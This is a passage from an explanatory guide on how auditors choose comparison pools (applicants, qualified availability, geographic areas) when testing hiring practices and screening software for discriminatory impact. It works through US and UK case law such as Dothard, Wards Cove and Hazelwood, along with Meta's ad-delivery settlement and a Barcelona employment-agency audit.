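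Alabama argued that she should have shown how the height and weight requirements affected actual applicants. The Court disagreed, because women who knew they didn't meet the requirements could see that applying would be pointless. It accepted national figures for adults instead.

| Requirement | Women excluded | Men excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Height of at least 5 ft 2 in | 33.29% | 1.28% |
| Weight of at least 120 lb | 22.29% | 2.35% |
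| Both together | 41.13% | Less than 1%, according to the Court |

The last figure for men must be a mistake, since the two requirements together cannot exclude fewer men than the weight requirement alone. The true figure is between 2.35% and 3.63%. The error makes little difference to the result. About 59% of women could meet both requirements, against at least 96% of men, which gives an impact ratio of about 0.6.

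If nobody who was too short or too light had applied, every applicant would have met the requirements and the ratio among applicants would have been exactly 1. A requirement therefore looks fairer in applicant records when it deters more of the people who would fail it. The Guidelines, which followed a year later, therefore allowed a finding of adverse impact on a smaller gap where an employer had disproportionately discouraged applicants from one group.

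Justice White dissented. He did not believe that women made up as large a share of the people interested in guarding prisons as they did of the population, and he wanted evidence that the requirements had distorted the pool. His doubt about interest was reasonable, but low interest alone would not change the ratio. If only one woman in 50 wanted the job, the requirements would still exclude 41% of those women, provided they were about as tall and heavy as women in general. The objection matters if women who want to be guards tend to be taller or heavier, because the national figures would then overstate the harm.

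*Dothard* therefore gives an auditor a reason to look beyond applicants when a requirement is public and people can judge for themselves whether they meet it. An advertisement that demands five years of unbroken employment is one example. A hidden penalty for career breaks in a scoring model can't deter people from applying, because they don't know about it, so the applicant records should capture its effect.

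### When applicants may want different jobs

The opposite complaint is that the pool includes people who never wanted the job. In *EEOC v. Sears, Roebuck & Co.* (1988), the EEOC accused Sears of keeping women out of commission sales jobs, which involved selling expensive goods such as appliances and car parts and could pay much more than other sales jobs. Between 1973 and 1980, women made up 61% of applicants for full-time sales jobs but only 27% of those hired into commission sales.

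Sears had not asked people to apply separately for commission jobs, so the EEOC built its pool from sales applicants in general. It adjusted for differences such as age, education and experience, but assumed that men and women with similar backgrounds were equally interested in the work. Sears said they were not. Its managers testified that women disliked the competition, the uncertain income and many of the products, and that managers had tried to recruit women and often failed. The company also relied on attitude surveys and on a historian, Rosalind Rosenberg, who testified that women's goals at work differed from men's.

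Ignoring other differences between applicants, a difference in interest would reduce the share of women from 61% to 27% only if women were about a quarter as likely as men to want the job. If they were half as likely, women would still make up 44% of the interested applicants. Some difference in interest is easy to believe, but to explain the figures Sears needed a very large one, or a smaller one combined with differences in qualifications.

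Sears won at trial in 1986, and the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, upheld the decision two years later. The appeals court held that the trial judge could reasonably accept Sears's evidence and find the EEOC's assumption of equal interest wrong, but it did not decide for itself how interested women were. Both courts also gave weight to the EEOC's failure to produce individual women who said Sears had turned them away. Judge Cudahy dissented on the hiring claims, objecting that the reasoning relied on stereotypes about women.

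The best-known criticism came from the legal scholar Vicki Schultz in *Telling Stories About Women and Work* (1990). She argued that judges in such cases treated women's job preferences as fixed before they met the employer. In her account, employers help create those preferences through where they recruit, how they describe jobs and how they treat the women who take them. Courts had often recognized this in earlier race cases, refusing to accept a lack of Black applicants as proof that Black workers lacked interest. Critics pointed to Sears's temperament test for sales applicants, which asked about activities such as hunting and football.

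Schultz's argument shows why an employer's impression of what women want is weak evidence, especially when the employer may have influenced those preferences, though it does not show that men and women at Sears wanted commission jobs equally. Applicants' own statements, made before anyone selected them, are better evidence. If Sears had put a box for commission sales on its application form, the EEOC could have compared the men and women who ticked it, then checked separately whether the form or the recruiting had discouraged women.

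Recommendation software has the same problem, but it is harder to see. A job site may show women fewer advertisements for sales jobs, record fewer clicks from them and treat this as proof that women are less interested, even though the clicks partly reflect what the site showed them. To separate interest from exposure, the site would have to show the same advertisements to comparable men and women and compare their responses.

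### Everyone the practice affects

British law starts with the practice being challenged and derives the comparison pool from it. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), the UK Supreme Court considered a test that civil servants had to pass to be eligible for certain promotions. A 2010 report found that Black and minority ethnic candidates passed at 40.3% of the rate of white candidates. Candidates aged 35 or over passed at 37.4% of the rate of younger candidates, and nobody could explain either gap.

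The court held that the claimants had to show that the test put both their group and themselves at a disadvantage. It rejected the Home Office's argument that they also had to show why. The employer could still justify the test, or show that a particular claimant had failed for an unrelated reason, such as not turning up. This rule helps people challenging opaque software, since they may be able to show that its scores differ between groups without being able to explain the difference.

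Lady Hale, who wrote the judgment, said that identifying the practice will generally also identify the pool, which consists of everyone the practice affects, for better or worse. In a companion case, Mr Naeem, a Muslim prison chaplain, challenged a pay scale that rewarded length of service. The Prison Service had not employed Muslim chaplains on salaries before 2002, so on average they had served for less time and earned less. His employer wanted to compare only the chaplains who had joined since then, which would have removed the disparity. The court included all the chaplains because the pay scale applied to all of them. Mr Naeem still lost, because the tribunal had found the pay scale justified.

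Under the British approach, the comparison group for an AI screener is everyone the software scored. The employer can't exclude people from that group just because something that happened earlier explains their low scores, though it can offer that explanation later as a justification. The approach is less helpful for deciding whether a practice affects people who never applied, and *Dothard* is more useful for that question.

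### The people who could have seen an advertisement

Advertising platforms have to define a pool before anyone applies. An advertiser chooses a broad audience, and the platform's software then decides which of those people see the advertisement, partly by predicting who will respond. Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through Optimization*, found that this second step alone could skew the audience. They ran job advertisements on Facebook with identical targeting, and those for lumber work reached an audience about 90% male, while those for supermarket cashiers reached one about 85% female.

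In June 2022 the US Justice Department accused Facebook's owner, Meta, of discriminating in the delivery of housing advertisements, and the two sides settled the case. Meta agreed to build the Variance Reduction System. As an advertisement runs, the system compares the sex and the race or ethnicity of the people who have seen it with those of the eligible audience, meaning active users who fit the advertiser's targeting choices. If the makeup of the two groups differs, the system adjusts the advertisement's chances of being shown to different users. Meta estimates race or ethnicity because it does not ask users for it.

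"Variance" here means the share of views that would have to go to people in different groups for the actual audience to match the eligible one, not the statistical variance in the earlier formula. If half the eligible users are women but women account for 38% of the views, the variance is 12%. With more than two groups, the calculation adds up the absolute differences between each group's share of eligible users and its share of views, then halves the total because each view that would have to move is counted twice, once for the group that loses it and once for the group that gains it.

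The settlement required Meta to keep 91.7% of the covered housing advertisements within a 10% limit for sex, and 81.0% within it for estimated race or ethnicity, by the end of 2023. Guidehouse, a consulting firm, was to verify Meta's compliance. The court's oversight was due to end on June 27, 2026, so those targets no longer bind Meta unless the parties or the court extended them.

In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) ran real advertisements and found that the system reduced variance but raised the cost of reaching each person, so an advertiser with a fixed budget reached fewer people. They also criticised the settlement for counting views instead of individuals, because showing an advertisement ten times to one woman then counts the same as showing it once to ten women. A platform could also meet the targets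 by showing housing advertisements to fewer people in every group.

The 10% limit also protects small groups poorly. Suppose a group makes up 8% of the eligible audience and the platform never shows its members the advertisement. If everyone else's views rise in proportion, the variance is 8% and the advertisement passes, even though the group's impact ratio is zero. An auditor who uses Meta's measure should also calculate each group's exposure rate.

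The eligible audience already reflects the advertiser's choices. If a landlord uploads a list of past customers that is 80% white and advertises only to them, the platform could match that racial mix exactly and report a variance of zero. The comparison also leaves out people who do not use Meta's platforms and includes users who are not looking for a home. It can show whether Meta's software skewed delivery within the eligible audience, but not whether the advertisement reached a fair share of the people who might have rented the flat.

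## Comparing against the people who could have been chosen

Applicant records can't settle complaints about an employer's recruiting, because recruiting determines who applies. The usual baseline for these complaints is the qualified people the employer could have recruited or promoted. Nobody keeps a list of these people, so an auditor has to estimate a group's share of them. American practitioners call that share the group's availability.

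For decades the Labor Department required federal contractors to estimate availability every year, separately for women and for minorities. The requirement came from Executive Order 11246, which President Johnson signed in 1965, and covered nonconstruction contractors with at least 50 employees and a contract worth at least $50,000. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but auditors can still use the method.

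### How contractors estimated availability

A contractor began by sorting its jobs into groups with similar duties, pay and opportunities for advancement. OFCCP's *Government Contractors, Affirmative Action Requirements* (2000), which set out the modern rules, gives an example of what goes wrong if the groups are too broad. A company has 300 professionals, 33% of them women. Women's availability for these jobs overall is 30%, so the company seems to have no shortage. But women hold 80% of the human resources jobs, where their availability is 54%. That surplus hides shortages of women among financial analysts (20% employed against 32% available) and electrical engineers (20% against 28%).

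The contractor then estimated external availability, meaning the group's share of people with the necessary skills in the area where the contractor recruited. Most of these figures came from the Census Bureau's EEO Tabulation, which counts workers by occupation, place, sex and race. In *Determining Availability*, OFCCP told contractors to use the edition covering 2006 to 2010, which the bureau released in 2012. The bureau later released an edition covering 2014 to 2018.

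These tables are only a rough guide to who is qualified. They count people by the work they do, so they miss anyone who could do the job but works in another occupation. Similar tables from Pennsylvania, which cover 471 occupations in the 2000 census, come with a warning that sampling errors can be relatively large for small occupations. Some jobs are not in the tables. Circa, a recruitment software company, found no match among 488 census categories for professionals who support a sales team. For jobs that usually go to new graduates, OFCCP suggested using figures on who was graduating.

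Internal availability is the group's share of the employees the contractor could promote or transfer into the job, including those it could reasonably train within the year. Contractors usually started with the jobs they had promoted people from before, known as feeder pools. In one of OFCCP's examples, a company promotes all its engineering managers from two groups of 100 project leaders each. One group includes 25 women and the other 20, so women's internal availability is 45 out of 200, or 22.5%.

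The last step was to combine the two estimates, with weights that reflected how the contractor expected to fill the jobs. The 20% in the screener example comes from a calculation of this kind. Group B makes up 22% of qualified workers outside the company and 14% of the employees it could promote. The employer fills three-quarters of these jobs from outside and a quarter from inside, so group B's availability is

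(0.75 × 22%) + (0.25 × 14%) = 16.5% + 3.5% = 20%

The weights can change the conclusion. If the employer filled half the jobs from inside, availability would be 18%, and a shortlist with 11 members of group B would be 1.8 standard deviations below the expected number instead of 2.25. An employer should therefore set the weights before it sees the result, using its records of how it filled past vacancies.

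The choice of feeder pool can matter even more. The Department of Labor's *Sample Affirmative Action Program (AAP)* describes a fictional company with 43 craft workers, four of them women (9.3%). The plan puts women's external availability at 40.2%, with a weight of 10%, and their internal availability at 44.6%, with a weight of 90%. The total is 44.2%, which suggests a severe shortage of women. But the plan gives no source for the 44.6%, and women make up only 31% of the company's workforce. If the company promoted craft workers only from its 26 operatives and labourers, two of whom are women, internal availability would be 7.7% and the total would be 10.9%, which would almost eliminate the shortage.

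Before 2000, contractors had to consider eight factors, including the size of the local minority population and the number of minority workers who were unemployed. OFCCP found that most contractors used only a few of the eight in their final estimates, and it reduced them to the external and internal factors. The change also made the baseline clearer, because a group's share of the local population is a poor estimate of its share of the area's electrical engineers.

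### When a gap called for a goal

The contractor next compared availability with the current makeup of the job group. OFCCP accepted four tests of whether a gap was large enough to require action. Suppose the screener's employer has 60 people in the job group, 10 of them from group B. At 20% availability, the expected number from group B is 12.

| Test | Calculation | Does the employer need a goal? |
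|---|---|---|
| Any difference | 16.7% is below 20% | Yes |
| One person | 10 is at least one below 12 | Yes |
| 80% rule | 16.7% ÷ 20% = 0.83 | No |
| Two standard deviations | 2 ÷ 3.1 = 0.6 | No |

Women's organizations and a labour organization wanted OFCCP to require the strictest test for everyone, while two law firms wanted contractors to keep the choice. OFCCP let contractors choose, so two employers with identical workforces could reach opposite conclusions. The standard deviation test was the most lenient here. Under that test, a contractor would not need to set a goal until group B had only five people in the job.

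A contractor with a large enough gap set a goal equal to the availability figure, which turned the baseline into a target. OFCCP wrote that setting a goal was "neither a finding nor an admission of discrimination" and that goals existed to guide recruiting and measure its results. An association of contractors replied that it saw no meaningful difference between goals and quotas. The difference depends on how an employer tries to reach the figure. It can advertise in more places, which changes who applies, or adjust a screener, which changes who is selected.

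An auditor applying this method to hiring software should compare availability with the people the software has recently put forward, rather than with the employer's whole workforce. A workforce reflects many years of hiring, some of it from before the employer bought the software or before the law applied. In *Hazelwood*, the U.S. Supreme Court held that an employer must have the chance to show that older hiring explains a gap in its workforce.

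### Which jobs need a qualified pool

Estimating who is qualified takes work, and for some jobs population figures are good enough. In *Teamsters v. United States*, a 1977 U.S. Supreme Court case, the government accused a national trucking company of giving its long-distance routes to white drivers and keeping Black and Spanish-surnamed workers in lower-paid jobs. All 57 of the company's long-distance drivers in Atlanta were white, while 22% of the metropolitan area's population was Black.

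The Court accepted comparisons with the general population, supported by testimony about particular workers. It explained a month later in *Hazelwood* that many people can drive a truck or learn to do so fairly easily. The exact baseline also didn't matter much because the company's record was so extreme. Even if only 10% of qualified drivers in Atlanta had been Black, the chance of picking 57 at random and getting no Black drivers would have been about one in 400.

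In *Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987), the Supreme Court said that the area's whole labour market is a suitable comparison for jobs that need no special expertise, but that jobs requiring special training call for a comparison with people who have that training. The case concerned a public agency in Santa Clara County, California, where women held none of the 238 skilled craft jobs. The agency promoted Diane Joyce to road dispatcher over Paul Johnson, who had scored slightly higher in an interview, and it took her sex into account under a voluntary affirmative-action plan. The Court upheld the promotion.

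Women made up 36% of the area's labour market, and the agency hoped to match that figure eventually. In the short term, it took account of how few women had the relevant skills, and it later set a goal of hiring three women for 55 expected openings in craft jobs. The Court said it would have doubted a plan to hire by labour-market share in every job category regardless of qualifications. An auditor can reasonably report the 36% as context for the absence of women, but it would have been a poor target for the next round of hiring.

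Two years later the Court applied the same reasoning to government contracts in *City of Richmond v. J. A. Croson Co.* (1989). Richmond, Virginia, required its main construction contractors to subcontract at least 30% of each contract's value to minority-owned firms. Half the city's residents were Black, but minority-owned firms had won only 0.67% of its main construction contracts over five years.

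The Court struck down the programme. Justice O'Connor wrote that the relevant comparison was with minority-owned firms qualified to do the work, and the city did not know how many there were. Their share of the contracts was close to what one would expect if they made up 1% of the qualified builders, but far too low if they made up 20%. *Croson* was a constitutional case about a government's use of race, not a Title VII case, but the statistical point is the same.

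### The cannery case

Employees sometimes compare different jobs within one company, which avoids the need for outside figures. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected such a comparison, five to four, in *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989). Two companies ran salmon canneries in remote parts of Alaska. Work on the canning lines was unskilled, and most of the workers were Filipino or Alaska Native. Most of the other jobs, such as engineer, carpenter and bookkeeper, were skilled and better paid, and most of the people in them were white.

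The canning workers sued, and an appeals court accepted the contrast between the two workforces as initial evidence of disparate impact. At one cannery, 52% of the canning workers were nonwhite, but only 17% of new hires in medical jobs were. The Supreme Court rejected the comparison because canning workers are not a sensible baseline for hiring doctors. If nonwhite people made up less than 17% of both the qualified applicants for medical jobs and the qualified labour market, the canneries had no shortage of nonwhite hires to explain.

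Justice White's second argument for the majority also covered the unskilled jobs away from the canning lines. The canneries hired many of their line workers through a union whose members were mostly nonwhite. If the canneries had stopped using the union, the contrast between the two workforces might have disappeared without any change in how they filled the better jobs. A useful check on any baseline is whether a decision unrelated to the one under audit can remove the disparity. If it can, the comparison is probably measuring that other decision.

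The dissenters thought the majority had overlooked how the canneries worked. The companies recruited for the two kinds of job through separate channels and did not promote from the canning lines. In 1971 a foreman told a student that the canning workers were "either Eskimo or Filipino" and that the company did not have the facilities to mix them with other groups. Justice Stevens also pointed out that anyone hired for either kind of job had to be willing to spend a season in remote Alaska. The canning workers had shown they were willing, but no one can tell from a census of Seattle carpenters how many of them would go.

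Both sides were partly right. Willingness to take a job is part of availability, so the canning workers were useful evidence of who was available for the unskilled jobs, but they didn't show how many nonwhite engineers or doctors the canneries could have hired. A better baseline would have been people with the relevant skills who had taken seasonal work in remote places, if that data existed.

Congress responded with the Civil Rights Act of 1991. One of the act's stated purposes, reprinted in Open Casebook, was to restore the meaning that "business necessity" and "job related" had before *Wards Cove*. Under the act, employers must prove that a practice has a business justification, whereas the Court had required workers to persuade the judge that it lacked one. Congress kept the Court's rule that workers must show the effect of each practice separately, but made an exception for decision-making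 processes whose parts cannot be separated for analysis. This exception could matter for software that merges hundreds of details about an applicant into one score.

Congress did not change the Court's choice of baseline. Workers who claim that an employer hired too few people from a group still generally have to compare the employer's hires with qualified people in the labour market or with qualified applicants. Congress also excluded the cannery workers' lawsuit from the new rules.

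### When the qualified workforce reflects past exclusion

The main objection to this baseline is that discrimination may have determined who is qualified. If colleges and employers kept a group out of engineering for decades, few of its members will be engineers today. An employer whose workforce matches the current supply of engineers will appear to have no disparity, and the comparison will not reflect the earlier exclusion.

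Justice Marshall made this argument in his dissent in *Croson*. He thought the city was right to compare the construction industry with the population if the question was whether past discrimination had kept minorities out of the industry. Counting only established minority-owned firms would leave out the people the industry had kept from starting one.

The usual reply is that a system should be judged only on what it changes. Adjusting a screener will not train anyone, and blaming the employer for a shortage of training might let the people responsible for it avoid scrutiny. The reply is right about who is responsible, but the shortage still matters. Marshall was asking about a whole industry's history, and the population is a reasonable baseline for that question.

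The reply fails when the job does not need the qualification, as with the diploma rule that the U.S. Supreme Court rejected in *Griggs*. Suppose the men in a North Carolina town were 20% Black and 80% white, and had finished high school at the statewide rates the Court cited, 12% for Black men and 34% for white men. Black men would then be 8% of the men with diplomas. An employer that demanded a diploma for work that didn't need one could have a workforce that was 8% Black and still match its "qualified" pool. An auditor should therefore ask for evidence that each requirement predicts performance before using it to define the pool.

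It also fails when the employer helped determine who became qualified. Suppose group B's internal availability is only 14% because the employer used to pass over group B members for junior jobs. If the employer starts filling 90% of its senior jobs from inside, group B's overall availability falls from 20% to 14.8%, and the 11 group B members on the shortlist are only 1.1 standard deviations below the expected number. The employer's past discrimination would have made its present results look better. An auditor can check for this by comparing group B's share of the junior jobs with its share of the people who were available for those jobs.

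In *Wards Cove*, the Court said its analysis would be different if the canneries' own practices had deterred nonwhite workers from applying. In *Teamsters*, it had already allowed workers who never applied to seek a remedy, provided they could prove that they would have applied if the company had not discriminated. Software can create the same problem. If an employer uses a screener to fill its entry-level jobs and later requires experience in those jobs for promotion, the screener's early mistakes reduce the number of people who qualify.

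OFCCP's rules offered a partial remedy by including employees who were not yet qualified but whom the contractor could reasonably train within a year. The rules still left out trainable people outside the contractor's staff and employees who needed more than a year of training.

### Barcelona's employment agency, stage by stage

*Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) uses both an outside population and internal records to audit Barcelona Activa, the city council's employment agency. The agency's analysts search for candidates on TalentClue, a commercial platform, and send employers a shortlist. The audit covers about 497,000 pairings of a candidate with a vacancy between September 2017 and September 2022.

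Galdón-Clavell first compared the agency's candidates with the city's labour force. Women made up 51.5% of the candidates and 47.6% of the labour force, so the agency was reaching them. People aged 55 and over made up 15.6% of the labour force, but the candidate data contained none. They may not have registered, analysts or employers may have excluded them, or someone may have removed them from the dataset. TalentClue lets analysts filter candidates by age and sex, but the agency does not record which filters they use. A complete absence suggests an age filter or a data cut-off more than ordinary weak recruiting, but the audit did not establish the cause.

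The agency's own records could not have shown that absence. The labour force is still an imperfect baseline for an employment agency, because it includes people who have jobs and are not looking for another. People looking for work would be a closer match to the population the agency serves.

The audit then followed the candidates through the later stages. Women made up 49.8% of the people hired, which means their hiring rate was about 0.93 times men's. This difference was not statistically significant, but the shortlists were less even.

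| Shortlisting rate | Women | Men | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs paying under €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| Jobs paying €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Jobs paying over €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Part-time jobs | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time jobs | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |
| Candidates aged 46 to 55 | 10.4% | 13.3% | 0.77 |

In some sectors, women's share fell at more than one stage. In real estate and architecture, their share of the agency's candidates was 26 percentage points below their share of the labour market. They made up 27.0% of the candidates the agency matched to vacancies in that sector, but only 14.6% of those it shortlisted. Better recruiting might help with the shortage of women candidates, but that shortage would not explain the drop between matching and shortlisting.

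The data can't explain that drop either, because they include nothing on candidates' skills or experience. The audit therefore has a labour-force baseline and an applicant baseline, but no baseline of qualified candidates. Education is not a good substitute for skills and experience. Candidates with degrees and other advanced qualifications were 40% to 42% less likely to make a shortlist than high-school graduates, perhaps because many of the vacancies were for entry-level work.

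Other problems make the figures less certain than they look. The same person can appear in many pairings, so tests that treat each pairing as independent overstate the statistical significance of the results. Galdón-Clavell reports that 24% of records lack information on gender, which is hard to reconcile with her count of more than 240,000 entries each for men and women. The lowest ratio for any gender, 0.295 for non-binary candidates compared with men, depends on only 285 records, about ten of which led to a shortlist.

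The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates shrank from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to less than 1.3 in 2022, while the overall rate fell from about 18% to 9%. If both rates had halved, the gap would have been a little over three points, so women's relative position seems to have improved as well. An audit that pooled all five years would miss this change, and one that covered only 2022 would have found a much smaller gap.

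### What remains of the practice

President Trump revoked Executive Order 11246 on January 21, 2025, ending contractors' duty to write these plans for women and minorities. In June 2026 the EEOC withdrew its decades-old guidance on affirmative action. Employers may still estimate availability to find weaknesses in their recruiting. Turning the estimate into a hiring goal is riskier now, because federal officials may treat choices made to meet the goal as discrimination.

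The commission also proposed ending the EEO-1, an annual workforce report it has required since 1966, in a two-to-one vote on July 21, 2026. Companies with at least 100 employees and federal contractors with at least 50 must report how many workers of each sex, race and ethnicity they have in ten broad job categories, according to ABC News' *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (2026). The reports typically cover more than 50 million workers at 73,000 employers. The vote opened a 30-day comment period, and the commission would still have to approve a final version.

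Andrea Lucas, who chairs the commission, argued that the reports may encourage employers to discriminate to diversify their workforces. Former Democratic commissioners and civil rights groups said the agency would lose an important tool for finding patterns of discrimination.

Losing the EEO-1 would matter to an auditor, but only to a limited extent. It counts people who already have jobs, in categories as broad as "Laborers", so it never measured who was qualified for a particular post. It did let auditors compare an employer with others in the same industry, which can reveal an unusual employer but not a problem that the whole industry shares.

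Auditors can still use the census occupation tables, but the tables get older every year, so auditors should give the years they cover next to the availability figure. Garger's *Steps to Determining Availability of Qualified Minority and Female Job Candidates* also points to data from local job services, colleges and training institutions. The EEOC has published combined EEO-1 figures up to 2023. It collected reports for 2024 but had not released them by July 2026. Employers' own records of hiring, promotion and training remain the best source for internal availability and for the weights.

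## Drawing the geographic boundary

An availability estimate depends on where the auditor draws the geographic boundary, because the share of qualified workers who belong to a group can differ greatly between a city and its suburbs. Moving the boundary a few miles can turn a severe shortage into an unremarkable result, even if the hiring figures stay the same. In the Supreme Court case *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977), much of the statistical evidence depended on whether the comparison should include one city's teachers.

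### A suburb and its city

The Hazelwood School District covers 78 square miles in the north of St. Louis County, Missouri. The county surrounds but does not include the city of St. Louis. Hazelwood hired its first Black teacher in 1969. It let principals choose their own teachers, and its only instruction was to hire the most competent person available. One principal testified that interviewing an applicant was "like dating a girl", according to the Eighth Circuit appeals court's ruling in *United States v. Hazelwood School District* (1976).

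The US government sued the Hazelwood School District in 1973, a year after Congress extended Title VII to public employers. In the 1973–74 school year, 22 of the district's 1,231 teachers were Black (1.8%). The trial judge compared the teachers with the district's pupils, of whom just over 2% were Black, and found no sign of discrimination. Pupils were a poor baseline because they can't apply for teaching jobs, and because using them would allow any district with few Black families to hire few Black teachers.

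The Eighth Circuit reversed the decision. It compared Hazelwood's staff with all the teachers in the city and county of St. Louis, 15.4% of whom were Black in the 1970 census. Hazelwood wanted to count only the county, where the figure was 5.7%, because the city's school system was trying to keep its teaching staff half Black.

Good applicant records might have made this argument less important, but the two sides disagreed about what the records showed. At oral argument in the Supreme Court, Hazelwood's lawyer said that 17 Black applicants had received offers and 52 had not, a success rate of about 25%, compared with 8% for the roughly 7,800 applications overall. The government's lawyer replied that nobody had tried to count every Black applicant. Investigators had looked for examples, partly by noting who had attended Black colleges, and the district destroyed application files after a year.

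The figures given by Hazelwood's lawyer make it hard to believe his claim that few Black applicants were missing from the count. If Black teachers had sent in even 5.7% of the applications, they would have sent about 445, and 17 offers would be a success rate of 3.8%. Leaving unsuccessful applicants off the list makes the success rate look too high.

### Two areas, two verdicts

In the two school years after Title VII began to apply, Hazelwood hired 405 teachers, 15 of them Black (3.7%). The Supreme Court compared that number with the figures for both areas in a footnote, using the standard deviation formula from *Castaneda*. The table also applies the trial judge's baseline to the same 405 hires.

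| Baseline | Black share | Expected among 405 | Standard deviation | Gap between the actual 15 and the expected number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazelwood's pupils | 2.3% | 9 | 3.0 | 1.9 standard deviations above |
| Teachers in the county | 5.7% | 23 | 4.7 | 1.7 standard deviations below |
| Teachers in the city and county | 15.4% | 62 | 7.3 | 6.5 standard deviations below |

The switching value is the baseline share at which the verdict changes. If an auditor sets the threshold at a shortfall of two standard deviations, the switching value for Hazelwood is 6.1%, where the expected number of Black teachers is just under 25. With a threshold of three standard deviations, the switching value is 7.7%.

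Both values, 6.1% and 7.7%, are much closer to the county's 5.7% than to the combined 15.4%, so Hazelwood had to exclude almost the whole city. Black teachers made up 42% of the city's teaching staff in 1970, so the city must have employed about 27% of the area's teachers to produce the combined figure. City teachers would only need to make up about 1% of the pool to raise the baseline to 6.1%, and about 5% to raise it to 7.7%.

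Hazelwood's hiring still looked suspect when measured against the county figure. Justice Stevens, the only dissenter, pointed out that the district had hired 15 Black teachers, less than two-thirds of the 23 expected. One of his law clerks calculated that chance would produce a disparity that large only about 5% of the time. That figure fits a calculation that counts only shortfalls. Including equally large surpluses would roughly double it.

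The number of hires also mattered. If Hazelwood had kept hiring at the same rate, the shortfall against the county figure would have reached two standard deviations after about 540 hires, or roughly one more year. The Court also compared the county figure with Hazelwood's whole teaching staff instead of its recent hires. That shortfall was more than five standard deviations, but the staff included people hired before Title VII applied to the district.

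*What Happened in Hazelwood* (1984) argues that such a significance test is not enough, because many of its assumptions do not fit real hiring. For example, the formula treats each hire as a random draw from everyone in the area, although a teacher who lives ten minutes away is more likely to apply than one who lives an hour away. The article prefers a standard that requires a gap to be statistically significant and also to break the four-fifths rule. With the county as the pool, Black teachers' implied selection rate was 64% of everyone else's, which would break the four-fifths rule, but the gap would not be significant at two standard deviations.

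### The Court's questions about the area

The Supreme Court did not choose between the two areas. It sent the case back to the trial court and thought that the right figure might well be somewhere in between. It listed five questions for the trial court to consider:

- Was the city already following its 50% policy in 1970, when the census counted its teachers?
- How much had the policy changed the racial makeup of the city's teachers?
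- How far had the city's recruiting drawn away teachers who might otherwise have applied to Hazelwood?
- How far would the city's Black teachers have preferred to work in a district such as Hazelwood?
- What did the experience of other districts in the county suggest about leaving the city out?

The Court noted that the 42% figure for 1970 could mean either that the policy had not started or that the city had not yet reached its goal. Hazelwood argued that the city's schools had an advantage in recruiting graduates of Harris Teachers College, which the city ran and whose 1973 graduating class was 60% Black.

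The argument about diverted teachers supports a figure between 5.7% and 15.4% more than it supports Hazelwood's 5.7%. Each Black teacher who took a city job instead of a suburban one raised the city's percentage and lowered the county's. If the policy only moved teachers within the area, the combined figure would still have been 15.4% without it, and the county's would have been higher than 5.7%. But some of the city's Black teachers may have wanted to stay there, and white teachers who missed out on city jobs would have been looking for work in the suburbs, so Hazelwood's actual pool could have had a smaller Black share than the combined area.

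Other districts' experience is useful only if they hired fairly. Stevens noted that Black teachers made up 10% of the staff in some of them. But the government's lawyer told the Court that several suburban districts had a history of all-white teaching staffs. The government had also brought a similar case against another St. Louis suburb, *United States v. School District of the City of Jennings*, and the appeals court thought the facts seemed comparable. If suburban districts had been turning Black teachers away, the county's 5.7% was partly a result of that discrimination, and using it as the baseline would have excused Hazelwood for doing the same.

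### Where the recruits lived

Stevens would have included the city because of where Hazelwood's teachers lived when they were hired. The Eighth Circuit had found that the district hired 176 teachers between October 1972 and September 1973. About a third of them lived in the city, and 40% lived in parts of the county outside Hazelwood. In all, about 80% lived in the city or county.

A third of Hazelwood's new teachers had come from the city, which is good evidence that teachers could commute from there. Hazelwood had offered no evidence on wages or commuting to counter this, though its lawyer told the Court that the district touched the city only at a small point and that little trade or communication passed between them there. The teachers' addresses don't show how many Black teachers in the city wanted suburban jobs. They don't show the recruits' race either, so most of the recruits from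 the city may have been white.

Stevens thought fair hiring would have produced perhaps 30 or 40 Black teachers. The actual 15 would be 2.8 standard deviations below an expected 30 and 4.2 below an expected 40. He also noted that the appeals court had identified 16 Black applicants whom Hazelwood had rejected because of their race. Adding them to the 15 it hired gives 31, which is within his range.

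Chief Judge Gibson, who dissented in the appeals court, thought the labour market covered several states because Hazelwood had recruited at colleges in Missouri, Illinois, Arkansas, Kansas and Oklahoma. But four-fifths of recent recruits lived in the city or county, which is hard to reconcile with a market that large. The colleges Hazelwood visited were also predominantly white. An area based on an employer's recruiting trips can include the bias the auditor is trying to measure.

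The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's file on *Hazelwood School District v. United States* lists no ruling after June 1977, so it doesn't show whether the trial court decided which area was right.

### Setting a recruitment area

Federal contractors had to make the same choice every year when they estimated availability. The Labor Department's definition, quoted by the human resources association SHRM, covers the area from which a contractor "usually seeks or reasonably could seek workers". An employer's records show where it usually recruits, but the auditor has to look beyond them to see where it reasonably could.

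The area also depends on the job. As Circa points out, one employer may need areas ranging from its immediate surroundings to the whole country. Few people would move across the country for an entry-level clerical job, but a physicist might move that far for a job in physics. An auditor should therefore draw a separate area for each group of similar jobs.

Auditors usually start by mapping where applicants and recent recruits lived when they applied. Addresses from current staff records are less useful because people often move closer to work after they start. Auditors can then use census commuting figures to add places from which people commute to similar jobs with other local employers. They should also check where the employer advertised and whether it left out any places within the same travelling time.

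The screener example shows why applicants' addresses are not enough. The employer's availability estimate assumed that group B made up 22% of qualified workers outside the company. Suppose there are 10,000 of these qualified workers, with 2,000 living in city neighbourhoods where 70% of them belong to group B and 8,000 in suburbs where 10% do. Group B then accounts for 2,200 of the 10,000, or 22%.

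If the employer leaves out the city neighbourhoods, the outside figure drops to 10%. With the internal figure and the weights unchanged, overall availability falls from 20% to 11%. The expected number on a shortlist of 100 is then 11, the same as the actual number. The earlier shortfall of 2.25 standard deviations disappears, although the applicants and the shortlist haven't changed.

The employer's choice of where to advertise affects any map drawn from applicants' addresses. If it never advertised in the city neighbourhoods, few applicants would live there. In this example, about 33 city residents among the 1,000 applicants would be enough to account for group B's 12% share of the applicant pool. Weighting each neighbourhood by its share of applicants would set the outside figure at 12% too, so the auditor would in effect still be comparing the shortlist with the applicant pool.

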